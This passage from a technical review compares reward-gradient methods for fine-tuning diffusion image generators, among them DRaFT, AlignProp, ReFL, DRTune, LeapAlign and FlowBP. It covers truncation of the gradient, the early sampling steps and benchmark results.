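A variant of DRaFT-LV that needs less computation calculates the reward's gradient with respect to the pixels only once, for the original image, and reuses it for the re-noised copies. Training was unstable and the model did not learn effectively. Clark and colleagues suggest that the gradient may differ between the original image and the copies. If so, a reward model's gradient changes considerably between images that look almost identical, and DRaFT-LV may work partly by smoothing out these changes.

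For AlignProp, Prabhudesai and colleagues draw a new K uniformly between 0 and 50 for every update, and always run the sampling chain to the end. They chose this method after full backpropagation made their model collapse. They argue that a small, fixed K biases training towards short-range effects, and that choosing K at random reduces this bias.

Random lengths reduce the bias but don't remove it. The i-th step from the end contributes to the gradient only when K is at least i, so the last step contributes to about 98% of updates, a middle step to about half and the first step to about 2%. If K is 1 or 2 with equal probability in the two-step example, the average derivative is −1.125, between the truncated −0.75 and the full −1.5. Dividing each term by its probability of being included would remove the bias, but the gradient formula in the AlignProp paper doesn't do this. That omission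 may well be an advantage, since the correction would multiply the first step's term, which contains a long Jacobian product, by about 50.

Random truncation also doesn't lower peak memory, because K is sometimes close to 50. AlignProp therefore still needs checkpointing. *Text2Stereo* (2025), which fine-tunes Stable Diffusion to produce stereo image pairs, also uses random truncation to avoid the collapse.

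### Why a last-step gradient changes the whole image

A gradient from the last step alone may improve more than fine texture, even though the composition of the image is fixed and little noise remains by then. Every step uses the same weights, so an update computed at the last step also changes what the network does at the other 49. However, the network receives the noise level as an input, so training could in principle alter its behaviour only at low noise.

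Clark and colleagues tested this by sampling with the original model for the first steps and switching on the trained LoRA weights for only the last M, with M between 2 and 50. The images changed substantially only when M was at least 10 to 20. If training had changed only the end of the chain, M = 2 or M = 5 would have been enough to reproduce the fine-tuned look. The reverse test, with the LoRA weights on for only the first M steps, also showed that they matter early in sampling. Both tests rely on looking at sample images rather than on scores, but the effect of M is large enough to see.

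Prabhudesai and colleagues ran a similar test on a model trained with AlignProp, switching the LoRA weights off for ten steps at a time. The weights mostly affected the image's content in the early steps and its fine detail in the late steps.

The DDIM formula helps explain why the effect spreads. At the last step, x_0 = (x_1 − σ_1 ε_θ)/α_1, so a change in the predicted noise changes the image by only σ_1/α_1 times that amount, which is small because σ_1 is small. Training therefore has to change the network's predictions a lot to make a visible difference at this step. If a similar change carries over to the early steps, where the predictions influence the image far more, the effect is much larger.

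This also means that the early steps learn only by generalisation. No term in the gradient measures whether changes to them raise the reward. If an update makes the early steps worse, later images will score lower, but the gradient will still only show how to adjust the last step.

Generalisation can still improve the content of images. Clark and colleagues used DRaFT-LV to fine-tune Stable Diffusion on a mixture of PickScore, HPSv2 and the aesthetic predictor. The fine-tuned model almost always drew "a raccoon washing dishes" correctly, while the original did so less than half the time. This is only one prompt, but a gradient that could only adjust texture would not have had this effect.

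### What the first experiments found

Xu and colleagues used ReFL to fine-tune Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ImageReward as the reward model. They then had people rank images from several methods for each of 466 real users' prompts and 90 deliberately difficult ones. ReFL's images beat the original model's in 58.8% of comparisons on the real prompts and 58.5% on the difficult ones.

The simplest competing method did nearly as well as ReFL. It fine-tunes on a dataset that labels poor images as such, and it beat the original model 55.2% of the time on real prompts. In direct comparisons, judges preferred ReFL only 52% of the time. Some of ReFL's gain may also come from its ordinary denoising updates, which used pictures selected for their aesthetic score. The comparison did not include a model trained with those updates alone.

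The two groups that compared different values of K both trained on HPSv2. Clark and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 for 10,000 updates and scored it on prompts from the HPSv2 benchmark. Prabhudesai and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 for 100 epochs. The papers report scores on different scales (0.3467 in one, 3.30 in the other), so the table converts both to the scale where the original model scores about 27.

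| Gradient passes through | Clark and colleagues | Prabhudesai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 26.95 | 27.4 |
| Last step (K = 1) | 34.67 | 29.1 |
| Last 5 steps | 35.00 | |
| Last 10 steps | 34.31 | 31.4 |
| Last 30 steps | 31.16 | |
| All 50 steps | 30.33 | collapsed |
| Random number of steps, 0 to 50 | | 33.0 |
| One random late step (ReFL) | 34.27 | |
| Last step, with re-noising (DRaFT-LV) | 35.36 | |

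In the DRaFT experiments, backpropagating through a few steps worked better than backpropagating through many, even for the same number of updates, so the advantage was not only that each update took less computation. With the aesthetic predictor and 45 prompts naming animals, results also got worse as K rose above 10. The most likely reason is that gradients explode when backpropagated through many steps.

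These scores come from the reward model used in training, so they measure how well each method optimises HPSv2, not how good the images are. DRaFT-LV's advantage over DRaFT-1 disappeared when Clark and colleagues trained both on PickScore instead and then measured HPSv2. DRaFT-LV scored 28.70 and DRaFT-1 scored 28.75.

Prabhudesai and colleagues also ran a human study on Amazon Mechanical Turk, with 500 responses for each comparison. Raters preferred AlignProp's images to ReFL's 71.2% of the time for quality and 65.0% for consistency with the prompt. The figures against the original Stable Diffusion were 79.2% and 65.6%.

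These percentages also give a rough idea of how good their version of ReFL was. If their method beats the original model 79.2% of the time and ReFL 71.2% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model implies that ReFL would beat the original in about 61% of comparisons on quality. That is close to the 58.8% that Xu and colleagues measured, so the baseline was probably fair. The same calculation for consistency with the prompt gives 51%, almost no improvement over the original. This fits Prabhudesai and colleagues' remark that ReFL doesn't change images at a semantic level, although a last-step gradient sometimes can, as in the raccoon example.

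### The dispute over how many steps to keep

The three groups disagree about training on the last step alone. Xu and colleagues write that it was very unstable and gave bad results, which is why ReFL picks a random late step. Clark and colleagues found it nearly the best choice. Prabhudesai and colleagues found it the worst of the three settings in their table, behind K = 10 and random K.

Xu and colleagues' warning is the weaker of the two objections to K = 1, because it is a single sentence without figures and the DRaFT experiments contradict it fairly directly. With the same hyperparameters, DRaFT-1 did slightly better than ReFL (34.67 against 34.27). ReFL trains without prompt guidance, but that doesn't explain the difference, since adding guidance changed its result little.

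The choice of which weights to train and the number format are more plausible causes. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the network in 16-bit precision and multiplied the reward loss by 0.001, while Clark and colleagues trained LoRA weights in 32-bit precision. The last step's gradient is already small because the network's output has little influence on the image there. Multiplying it by 0.001 and storing it in 16 bits could lose much of it to rounding, though this is only a guess. A lack of regularisation is a less likely cause, since ReFL's denoising updates should make training more stable.

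The disagreement between the DRaFT and AlignProp results is harder to explain, because the setups have so much in common. Both groups trained LoRA weights on closely related versions of Stable Diffusion, with HPSv2 as the reward and 50 DDIM steps. Yet going from K = 1 to K = 10 lowered the score by 0.4 points in one case and raised it by 2.3 in the other. The sampler and the reward model therefore can't be responsible. Four differences remain:

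- The AlignProp learning rate was five times as high, 0.001 against 0.0002.
- The AlignProp runs used 2,400 training prompts. The DRaFT runs used the much larger training set that comes with HPSv2.
- The DRaFT runs had a weight decay of 0.1, which pulls the LoRA weights towards zero and so the model towards its original state.
- The runs had different lengths, 100 epochs against 10,000 updates.

The length of the training run is unlikely to explain the reversal. In the DRaFT experiments, a small K gave both faster learning and a higher final score, so a shorter run should also have favoured K = 1. Weight decay is also an unlikely explanation, because Clark and colleagues say it improved results only slightly.

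The learning rate is the most likely explanation. Because AdamW rescales gradients, a last-step gradient moves the weights about as far as a full one. A large movement may do little visible harm at the last step, but it can do a lot at the early steps, which the gradient leaves out. Some evidence for this comes from the AlignProp project page, where ReFL over-optimised the aesthetic reward by the 14th update. In the DRaFT experiments with the same reward, the standard run lasted 2,000 updates.

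That observation doesn't fit well with Prabhudesai and colleagues' own account that backpropagating through only a few steps underfits the reward, because a model can't easily be both underfitted and over-optimised. They made the two observations with different rewards, so both may be right. But a learning rate that is too high could also produce both, by ruining the images quickly under one reward and stalling progress under the other.

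Even so, the learning rate doesn't explain everything. At the same rate of 0.001, full backpropagation made the model collapse but random K worked well, even though about a fifth of its updates pass through more than 40 steps. The DRaFT runs used one set of hyperparameters for every K, so they don't show how well full backpropagation would work with settings tuned for it. Neither group's table gives the spread over repeated runs. A comparison that tuned the learning rate separately for each K would settle much of the question.

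More recent evidence supports keeping the gradient for a few steps rather than one. *Diffusion-DRF* fine-tunes a video generator with 25 sampling steps and evaluates it on VBench-2.0, which is separate from the training reward. The original model scores 52.99. Training with K = 1 gives 53.16, and K = 4 gives 55.38, with each extra step adding less than the one before. Of these two gains, only the one from K = 4 exceeds the variation of about 0.26 points across three runs of the full method. The reward came from a vision-language model answering questions about objects, motion and physics. These properties depend on the layout of the video more than aesthetic scores do, which may be why the last step alone was not enough.

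The best K may also vary between generators. *EasyTune* (2026), which fine-tunes a diffusion model that generates motion, finds that the product of Jacobians shrinks towards zero for the early, noisy steps, whereas Clark and colleagues found that gradients grew with K. A large K adds computation but little signal if the product shrinks, and lets the early steps dominate the update if it grows. Logging the gradient norm for a few values of K at the start of training shows which case applies.

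A K of around 5 is a reasonable default, because keeping a few extra steps helped considerably in some experiments and did little harm in the rest. In the DRaFT experiments, K = 5 scored slightly higher than K = 1, and K = 10 scored only slightly lower than K = 1. In the other two sets of experiments, K = 4 and K = 10 were clearly better than K = 1. If memory allows only one step, DRaFT-LV is the better version of K = 1, although its advantage showed up only on the reward it was trained on.

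### Practical settings

These are the settings of four runs that use a truncated gradient.

| Run | Weights trained | Learning rate | Images per update | Hardware | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReFL, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Whole denoising network | 0.00001 | 64, plus 64 real pictures | 8 A100 GPUs (40 GB) | 1 epoch, 20,000 samples |
| DRaFT, small | LoRA, rank 8 | 0.0004 | 4 | 4 TPUv4 chips | 2,000 updates, 1.5 hours |
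| DRaFT, large | LoRA, rank 32 | 0.0002 | 16 | 16 TPUv4 chips | 10,000 updates, 8 hours |
| Diffusion-DRF, 1.3-billion-parameter video model | Whole denoising network | 0.00001 | 16 | 16 A100 GPUs (80 GB) | Collapses after about 3,000 updates |

LoRA rank is the inner dimension of the added matrices. The learning rate depends on which weights the developer trains. Runs that change the network's own weights use 0.00001, while the DRaFT runs, which train LoRA weights, use a rate 20 to 40 times as high. It is easy to make the mistake of copying a learning rate from one kind of run to the other.

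The small DRaFT setting is for narrow tasks, such as raising the aesthetic score on a few dozen prompts, and takes 6 chip-hours. The large setting is for general preference rewards and takes 128 chip-hours. In the large runs, the learning rate stays constant for the first 100 updates and then falls as the inverse square root of the number of updates, reaching a tenth of its initial value at the end. Clark and colleagues say that this decay helps slightly but isn't essential. They applied LoRA to the feed-forward and cross-attention layers and used a guidance weight of 7.5 in both training and sampling.

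The combined reward used weights of 10 for PickScore, 2 for HPSv2 and 0.05 for the aesthetic predictor. The gradients of the three rewards differ greatly in size, so equal weights would have let one reward dominate. The weights were chosen by trying a few settings and looking at the images.

AlignProp needs less hardware than its 50-step chain suggests. Prabhudesai and colleagues used four A100 GPUs and took 48 minutes to bring the HPSv2 score to 28. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes a ready-made AlignProp trainer, and Hugging Face recommends one A100 to run it. Several of its defaults deserve a second look:

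- **Batch size.** Each update uses a single image, at a learning rate of 0.001. The small DRaFT runs used four images and less than half that rate. Gradient accumulation can make the batch larger.
- **Sampler noise.** The parameter eta is 1.0, which in the usual DDIM convention means that the sampler adds fresh noise at every step. In Prabhudesai and colleagues' own comparison, sampling without this noise gave a much higher reward, so 0 is probably the better value.
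- **Truncation.** Random truncation is on. Hugging Face suggests turning it off to save memory, which by default sets K to 1. This replaces the best setting in the AlignProp comparison with the worst, and leaves the learning rate at 0.001. A developer who does this should also try a rate between 0.0002 and 0.0004, where last-step training worked well in the DRaFT experiments.

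## Getting the reward gradient to the early steps

Truncation gives the early sampling steps no gradient of their own, yet those steps determine what the image contains and how it is arranged. *CAST* (2026) locates this stage in three large generators by decoding the one-step estimate after every step and measuring its CLIP similarity to the prompt. The similarity rises steeply and then levels off, with the sharpest bend after about 11% of the chain for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, 14% for Qwen-Image-2512 and 21% for FLUX.2-dev. By then the estimates already show the main layout. In *Keystone* (2026), which uses a sampler that adds noise at every step, redrawing the noise at one of the first steps changes whether the image has the right objects, counts, colours and positions far more often than redrawing it later.

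ImageReward's scores could not separate good images from bad ones until about step 30 of 40. *Keystone* attributes this to reward models learning to compare finished images, which makes their scores depend on texture, edges and fine detail that early estimates lack. To train the early steps, a method therefore has to bring the gradient back from a finished image or give the reward model something that closely resembles one.

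Late-step methods change the early steps only because all steps share the same weights. In Liang and colleagues' sample images, generators trained with ReFL and DRaFT-LV roughly keep the original model's layouts.

Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Explore or Converge?*, apply the preference reward only in the middle of the chain. They leave out the early steps because, they argue, the final score correlates only weakly with what happens while the latent is mostly noise. They train with a policy gradient, which has to infer a step's effect from random variation in the scores. Their argument is weaker for a reward gradient, which computes the effect directly. It still applies in part, because the finished image can respond very sharply to changes at an early step, and the computed effect then holds only for tiny updates.

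### Stopping the gradient at each step's input

In an Euler chain, the reward gradient explodes or vanishes because of the factors D_i, and D_i differs from the identity only because the network's output depends on x_i. The group behind HPSv2 removed this dependence from the backward pass. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Reward Supervisions for Tuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, introduced DRTune, which applies a stop-gradient (sg) to the network's input at every step:

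x_{i−1} = x_i − h_i v(sg(x_i))

The sampler still produces the same image, but every D_i becomes the identity in the backward pass, and the gradient reduces to its direct terms:

− Σ h_i ∂v(x_i)/∂θ

In the two-step example, this gives −0.75 − 1.0 = −1.75 instead of −1.5, because the nested +0.25 is missing. Multiplying by the reward's derivative of −0.25 gives 0.4375 instead of 0.375. This error is much smaller than with truncation to the last step, which gives only half the correct value. In a real network, the error isn't guaranteed to be smaller, because the nested terms can be larger than the direct ones.

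The direct terms don't depend on each other, so the developer can compute any subset of them. DRTune trains K equally spaced steps with a random offset and runs the others without storing activations. It also stops sampling early, at a random one of the last m steps, as ReFL does. In tests with chains of 20 to 50 steps, the best K was about a tenth of the chain length and the best m about four tenths, which gives K = 5 and m = 20 for 50 steps.

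The part of the gradient that DRTune's stop-gradient removes depends on what the network predicts. In a DDIM chain with a noise-predicting network, x_i enters the next latent directly, multiplied by α_{i−1}/α_i, as well as through the network. The stop-gradient doesn't block this direct path. Multiplying these factors over all the later steps gives 1/α_{i−1}, which is large for early steps. Rewriting the same network to predict velocity would leave the images unchanged but change the DRTune gradient, so a learning rate or clipping limit chosen for one version may not suit the other.

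Wu and colleagues compared DRTune with earlier methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5, giving each method two hours on four A100 GPUs for each of seven rewards. One reward measured how far an image differs from its mirror image, with a CLIP score added to keep the image on topic. The table shows four of the seven rewards. HPSv2.1 is a revised version of HPSv2.

| Method | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | Aesthetic score | Symmetry error (lower is better) |
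|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReFL, stopping in the last 20 steps | 39.43 | 0.2491 | 9.91 | 0.733 |
| DRaFT-LV | 39.02 | 0.2477 | 9.62 | 0.765 |
| DRaFT-10 | 37.62 | 0.2456 | 8.32 | 0.725 |
| AlignProp | 34.04 | 0.2297 | 6.63 | 0.784 |
| DRTune | 40.63 | 0.2492 | 10.36 | 0.055 |

DRTune does far better than ReFL on the symmetry reward but has little or no lead on the preference scorers. The symmetry result is the clearest evidence that some rewards require a gradient at the early steps, because making a picture mirror-symmetric means changing its layout, and the last steps can only change details.

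AlignProp also sends gradients to early steps, but it did worst on every reward shown, probably because of the settings. All methods trained LoRA weights at a learning rate of 0.00002, a fiftieth of the rate that Prabhudesai and colleagues used for AlignProp. AlignProp's updates are also slow, so it completed fewer of them in two hours. The shared settings explain less of the symmetry result for ReFL and DRaFT-LV, since both learned the other rewards well at the same rate.

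The stop-gradient also helped the older methods. Without it, the gradient norm rose rapidly once training covered 15 or more steps, and backpropagation through the full chain failed to improve the reward. Adding the stop-gradient prevented this rapid rise in the norm, and AlignProp reached a given reward in about half as many updates.

Wu and colleagues then used DRTune to train the larger SDXL on HPSv2.1, with 25 sampling steps, K = 3 and 1,900 updates. They stopped training early because longer training made images worse, and they scaled the LoRA weights to 0.7 when generating. Three people compared the images for each of 400 prompts, and the tuned model won 69% of comparisons with SDXL and 37% with Midjourney v5.2. Its win rate over SDXL was lowest for photographs. The study didn't include an SDXL model trained only on late steps, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from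 training the early steps.

### Recovering a clean image from known noise

Direct-Align avoids backpropagating through the sampling chain. It is the first half of SRPO, a method Shen, Li and colleagues (2025) developed for FLUX.1-dev in *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*. The developer mixes a finished image x_0 with noise ε at any chosen level, as in ordinary diffusion training.

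Because the developer knows ε, subtracting σ_i ε from the noisy x_i and dividing by α_i would recover x_0 exactly. That would involve no network and so give no gradient for the weights. Direct-Align therefore uses the network's prediction for a small share Δ of the noise and the known ε for the rest:

estimate = (x_i − Δ ε_θ(x_i) − (σ_i − Δ) ε) / α_i

Substituting x_i = α_i x_0 + σ_i ε shows what the reward model receives:

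estimate = x_0 + (Δ/α_i) (ε − ε_θ(x_i))

This is the original image plus a multiple of the network's prediction error. An ordinary one-step estimate is the case Δ = σ_i. With 95% noise (σ_i = 0.95, α_i = 0.05), the one-step estimate multiplies the error by 19, while Δ = 0.025 multiplies it by only 0.5. In Shen and colleagues' examples, the recovered image has the right coarse structure 5% of the way through denoising and looks almost identical to the original at 25%.

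The backward pass needs one network call at any noise level. DRaFT-LV already did something similar at the last step, and Direct-Align extends the idea to every level. Direct-Align has no term for how later sampling steps would respond to a change at an early one, so it assumes that a better noise prediction at level i carries straight through to the finished image.

In practice, the developer adds noise to the same image at several levels, scores each recovered image and combines the gradients, discounting those from late steps. A human evaluation supports this discount. Shen and colleagues trained three versions on PickScore without the discount, one on the noisiest quarter of levels, one on all levels and one on the cleanest quarter. For each of 200 prompts, annotators compared the three images and marked the worst one if it was oversaturated, too smooth or short of detail. They marked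 the version trained on the cleanest quarter much more often, and still marked the version trained on all levels fairly often.

A larger study is less encouraging for early-step gradients. Ten trained annotators and three experts rated images for 500 prompts, and the table gives the percentage of images rated excellent. The four trained models used HPSv2.1 as the reward.

| Model | Realism | Aesthetics | Overall | GenEval |
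|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev, unchanged | 8.2 | 9.8 | 5.3 | 67.8 |
| ReFL | 5.5 | 6.6 | 3.1 | 65.6 |
| DRaFT-LV | 8.3 | 9.7 | 4.7 | 63.6 |
| Direct-Align | 5.9 | 8.7 | 3.9 | 66.8 |
| SRPO | 38.9 | 40.5 | 29.4 | 66.5 |

Direct-Align scored lower than both the unchanged model and DRaFT-LV, which trains only the last step. The full SRPO method did far better, but it also replaces the reward with the difference between two scores for the same image, so most of its improvement must come from that change or from combining it with Direct-Align. On GenEval, Direct-Align lost less than the late-step methods but did not improve on the unchanged model.

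### Replacing the chain with two leaps

LeapAlign keeps a connection between steps and limits the gradient to two of them. One update works as follows:

1. Sample an image in the usual way, and keep the latents.
2. Pick two steps at random, k and j, with k the noisier one. Their times are t_k and t_j.
3. Jump from x_k towards x_j with one long Euler step, x̂_j = x_k − (t_k − t_j) v(x_k).
4. Replace the value of x̂_j with the real latent x_j, but let the gradient pass through x̂_j.
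5. Jump from x_j to the end with x̂_0 = x_j − t_j v(x_j), and replace its value with the real image x_0 in the same way.
6. Score x_0 and backpropagate through the two jumps.

The replacement in steps 4 and 5 uses the expression x̂_j + sg(x_j − x̂_j), where sg is the stop-gradient operator. The expression equals x_j but has the derivative of x̂_j. Liang and colleagues call this a latent connector. The reward model therefore always scores the finished image, and the GPU holds the activations of only two network calls.

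The resulting gradient has three terms:

∂x_0/∂θ = − t_j ∂v(x_j)/∂θ − (t_k − t_j) ∂v(x_k)/∂θ + t_j (t_k − t_j) (∂v(x_j)/∂x_j) (∂v(x_k)/∂θ)

The two-step example is the case with t_k = 1 and t_j = 0.5, where the leaps coincide with the sampling steps. The formula's terms, in order, are then the same −0.75, −1.0 and +0.25 as before, and the gradient is exact.

The nested term contains a Jacobian and can be very large in a real network, so LeapAlign multiplies it by a factor α between 0 and 1. (This α is unrelated to the α_i of the noise schedule.) In the code, the network at step j receives αx_j + (1 − α) sg(x_j), which equals x_j but passes back only a fraction α of the gradient. In the example, α = 0.3 reduces the nested term to 0.075 and gives a total of −1.675. Setting α to 0 gives −1.75, the same as DRTune with both steps active.

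With more than two steps, the leaps become approximate. If the example's chain takes four steps of 0.25 instead, its latents are 2, 1.75, 1.531, 1.340 and 1.172. A leap from the start to the midpoint lands at 1.5 instead of 1.531. LeapAlign with α = 1 gives a derivative of −1.516, which is off by 13% from the exact value of −1.340.

To limit the damage from bad leaps, Liang and colleagues measure the average absolute gaps d_j and d_0 between the predicted and real latents and multiply the loss by

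1 / (max(d_j, 0.1) + max(d_0, 0.1))

The weight is at its maximum of 5 when both leaps are accurate and falls to 1.25 when the gap is 0.4 at both points. A stop-gradient on the weight keeps training from optimizing it directly.

#### LeapAlign's own tests

Liang and colleagues trained all the weights of FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2.1 for 300 updates, with 64 images per update, a learning rate of 0.00001 and 16 GPUs. LeapAlign raised the average score from 0.308 to 0.409, while their versions of ReFL, DRaFT-LV and DRTune reached 0.385 to 0.388. On ImageReward, which the training did not use, LeapAlign scored 1.51 and the other three scored between 1.34 and 1.36. The difference on PickScore was much smaller, 23.71 against 23.52 to 23.64. LeapAlign also led on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and when PickScore or HPSv3 was the reward.

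To test composition, they trained on 50,000 prompts of the kinds GenEval uses, still with HPSv2.1 as the reward. The GenEval score rose from 65.4 to 74.2 with LeapAlign and to 71.0 with DRTune. ReFL's scores in the six categories average 70.1. LeapAlign's lead is substantial, but DRTune is less than a point ahead of ReFL, although only DRTune trains the early steps, so training them was evidently not enough on its own to produce a large gain over ReFL.

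In the ablations, removing the nested gradient lowered the HPSv2.1 score only from 0.4092 to 0.4064, so LeapAlign kept 97% of its improvement without the term that most distinguishes it from DRTune. Keeping the nested gradient at full strength did worse than scaling it by α = 0.3. In a separate run, where the noisier step received only its nested gradient, full strength also raised the gradient norm substantially. The best α depends on the reward model. Liang and colleagues used 0.3 for HPSv2.1 but 0.1 for PickScore and HPSv3.

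Most of LeapAlign's advantage over DRTune must therefore come from other parts of the design. Scoring the finished image worked better than scoring the one-step estimate, and weighting leaps by their accuracy helped too. Even a version with a single leap beat DRTune and ReFL. Three leaps used more memory than two without improving the result.

In one ablation, Liang and colleagues chose k and j only from the cleaner half of the chain, and GenEval scores were lower than when they chose them from the whole chain. This is the most direct evidence that early-step gradients improve composition, although the restriction shortened the leaps as well as excluding the noisier early steps.

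### Replaying the recorded chain

Training can fail when a leap lands far from its target. Wang and colleagues found that spikes in LeapAlign's final gap, d_0, could coincide with a collapse of the reward. The reward model computes its gradient at the real image x_0, but backpropagation applies that gradient to a leap that ended at a different point.

Their framework, FlowBP, avoids the gap by replaying the chain that the sampler actually followed. The sampler first runs without gradients and records every latent and velocity. The developer then chooses a few active steps, recomputes their velocities with gradients, and adds everything up again:

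x_0 = x_N − Σ h_i ṽ_i

Here ṽ_i is the recomputed velocity at an active step and the recorded velocity at every other step. The two have the same value, so the sum reproduces the finished image, but only the active steps contribute to the gradient. Wang and colleagues built three methods on this framework.

**FlowBP-Sparse** applies a stop-gradient to the input of every active step, so its gradient consists of direct terms, as in DRTune. In the four-step example with the first and third steps active, the gradient is −0.25 × (2 + 1.531) = −0.883. An optional factor compensates for the inactive steps. Here the active steps cover half the total time, so full compensation doubles the gradient to −1.766.

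**FlowBP-Bridge** splits the chain at a step j and lets a fraction α of the gradient cross the split, which adds a nested term with one Jacobian. Like LeapAlign, it connects early and late steps, but its replay reproduces x_j exactly, so there is no mismatch to correct.

**FlowBP-Lagrange** uses LeapAlign's two leaps but makes them more accurate. It fits a polynomial through the velocities at several recorded steps within a leap and integrates it, much as Simpson's rule does with three points. This follows a curved path more closely than a single velocity can. Connectors cover the remaining gaps.

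Wang and colleagues describe any method of this kind by four choices: what the reward model scores, which steps are active, how much weight each step has, and how much of the nested gradient remains. The table also uses these choices to describe full backpropagation, the truncated methods and Direct-Align.

| Method | Reward model scores | Active steps | Weight of a step | Nested gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
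| Full backpropagation | Finished image | All | h_i | All |
| DRaFT-K | Finished image | Last K | h_i | All within the last K |
| AlignProp | Finished image | Last K, with K random | h_i | All within the last K |
| ReFL | One-step estimate | One random late step | t_i | None |
| DRaFT-LV | Finished image and re-noised copies | Last step | t_1 | None |
| DRTune | One-step estimate | K evenly spaced | h_i, or t_i for the final jump | None |
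| Direct-Align | Image recovered with known noise | Any noise level | Δ/α_i | None |
| LeapAlign | Finished image | Two random steps | Length of the leap | One Jacobian, scaled by α |
| FlowBP-Sparse | Finished image | K random, mostly late | h_i | None |
| FlowBP-Bridge | Finished image | K random, mostly late | h_i | One Jacobian, scaled by α |
| FlowBP-Lagrange | Finished image | A few in each leap | From the polynomial | One Jacobian, scaled by α |

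The first image that DRaFT-LV scores is the finished one, because the jump from x_1 to time 0 is the last sampling step. Its entry here therefore differs from the original classification by Wang and colleagues, who list its input as a one-step estimate that doesn't look like a natural image.

An ablation shows that the choice of what to score matters. ReFL and DRTune were changed to score the finished image by replaying the chain, with nothing else changed. On FLUX.1-dev, HPSv2.1 rose from 0.3930 to 0.3993 for ReFL and from 0.3920 to 0.4004 for DRTune, and all four held-out rewards also rose. The modified ReFL reached a PickScore of 23.81, slightly above all three FlowBP methods, while training only one late step per image. The change requires running the sampler to the end but uses no extra memory for activations.

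### The comparison on three generators

Wang and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, FLUX.1-dev and the nine-billion-parameter FLUX.2-Klein-base with HPSv2.1 as the reward. They used 25 sampling steps, 64 images per update and 250 to 300 updates. The PickScore and GenEval columns are for FLUX.1-dev.

| Method | HPSv2.1, SD3.5 | HPSv2.1, FLUX.1 | HPSv2.1, FLUX.2 | PickScore | GenEval |
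|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.2881 | 0.3016 | 0.2873 | 22.59 | 63.3 |
| ReFL | 0.3872 | 0.3930 | 0.4272 | 23.69 | 65.9 |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.3818 | 0.3900 | 0.4233 | 23.63 | 68.3 |
| DRTune | 0.3870 | 0.3920 | 0.4122 | 23.67 | 66.8 |
| LeapAlign | 0.3924 | 0.4063 | 0.4246 | 23.62 | 67.4 |
| FlowBP-Sparse | 0.3939 | 0.4081 | 0.4384 | 23.75 | 68.2 |
| FlowBP-Bridge | 0.3966 | 0.4119 | 0.4387 | 23.80 | 68.8 |
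| FlowBP-Lagrange | 0.3998 | 0.4134 | 0.4321 | 23.78 | 69.9 |

The FlowBP methods lead on the training reward for all three generators. LeapAlign's advantage over the older methods is less consistent. It is clear on FLUX.1-dev, but on FLUX.2, ReFL scores slightly higher, and LeapAlign has the lowest PickScore of the trained models.

The size of FlowBP's lead is uncertain because its developers ran the competing methods themselves. They tuned several settings of their own methods for each generator, including the nested-gradient factor, which ranges from 0.1 to 1.0 for FlowBP-Bridge. They ran each older method with the same settings on every generator. FlowBP-Lagrange also selects its leaps differently from LeapAlign, so better integration may not explain the whole difference in their results.

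A competing method can produce quite different results depending on who runs it. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, DRaFT-LV improved HPSv2.1 by 0.094 in these experiments but by 0.054 in those of Liang and colleagues. The runs differed in length, 250 updates against 200, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of 0.040, which is more than five times as large as FlowBP-Lagrange's lead over LeapAlign on this generator.

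### How much the early steps add

GenEval should favour methods that train the early steps, because it tests objects, counts, colours and positions, and the early steps determine this composition. Yet DRaFT-LV, which computes gradients only at the last step, scored 68.3 in the FlowBP comparison, ahead of LeapAlign at 67.4 and DRTune at 66.8. GenEval uses 553 prompts with four images each, so the standard error of the difference between two models would be about 1.2 points even if all the images were independent. DRaFT-LV and LeapAlign are therefore best regarded as tied, but even a tie is a poor result for LeapAlign, because it was designed to reach the early steps.

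FlowBP-Lagrange beat DRaFT-LV by 1.6 points, entirely because of attribute binding, which tests whether each object has the right colour when a prompt names two objects. FlowBP-Lagrange scored 60.0 in this category and DRaFT-LV scored 50.0. Across the other five categories combined, DRaFT-LV was very slightly ahead. DRaFT-LV had the best counting score of all the methods, 75.0. For spatial position, it scored 23.3, FlowBP-Lagrange scored 23.8, and FlowBP-Bridge had the best score, 27.3.

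FlowBP-Sparse barely trains the early steps. It selects step i with probability proportional to (N − i + 1)^β, with β = 4 for FLUX.1-dev. For a 25-step chain, about 3% of the draws fall in the first 12 steps and roughly one in 2,000 falls in the first five, around where *CAST* reports that the layout forms in other generators. The method still improved GenEval by almost five points. Most of that gain must have come from late-step gradients and the weights that all steps share.

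The reward model may be part of the reason. HPSv2, the predecessor of the HPSv2.1 reward used here, scored at chance on spatial relations in Su and colleagues' tests. If HPSv2.1 has the same weakness, its gradient can't train the generator to place objects correctly, even when it reaches the early steps. By contrast, the symmetry reward in the DRTune experiments measured the arrangement of the image directly, and the late-step methods failed completely on it.

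Whether early-step gradients are worth computing depends on the reward. For a general preference scorer, DRaFT-LV or a version of ReFL that scores finished images is a sensible starting point, and a more complicated method should be used only if it beats that baseline on a held-out test. For a reward that depends on layout, a developer should train steps from across the whole chain. DRTune's stop-gradient is the simplest way to do this, and FlowBP's replay also lets the reward model score the finished image.

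Neither Liang and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues report a human evaluation of their images. This is a serious gap, because they raised the reward much more than the experiments that did include human judges. In the SRPO study, ReFL raised FLUX.1-dev's HPSv2.1 score by only 0.009, yet annotators rated fewer of the fine-tuned model's images excellent than the original model's. LeapAlign and the FlowBP methods raised HPSv2.1 by about 0.1.

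### Reward models that score noisy latents

Some recent work on video changes the reward model instead of the path of the gradient. *Video Generation Models Are Good Latent Reward Models* (2025) builds a scorer from a video generator, which can already process latents at every noise level. After training across noise levels, the scorer reached 85.5% accuracy, with its best results at t = 0.8, where the latent is still mostly noise. A conventional scorer based on a vision-language model gave erratic scores as the noise level changed.

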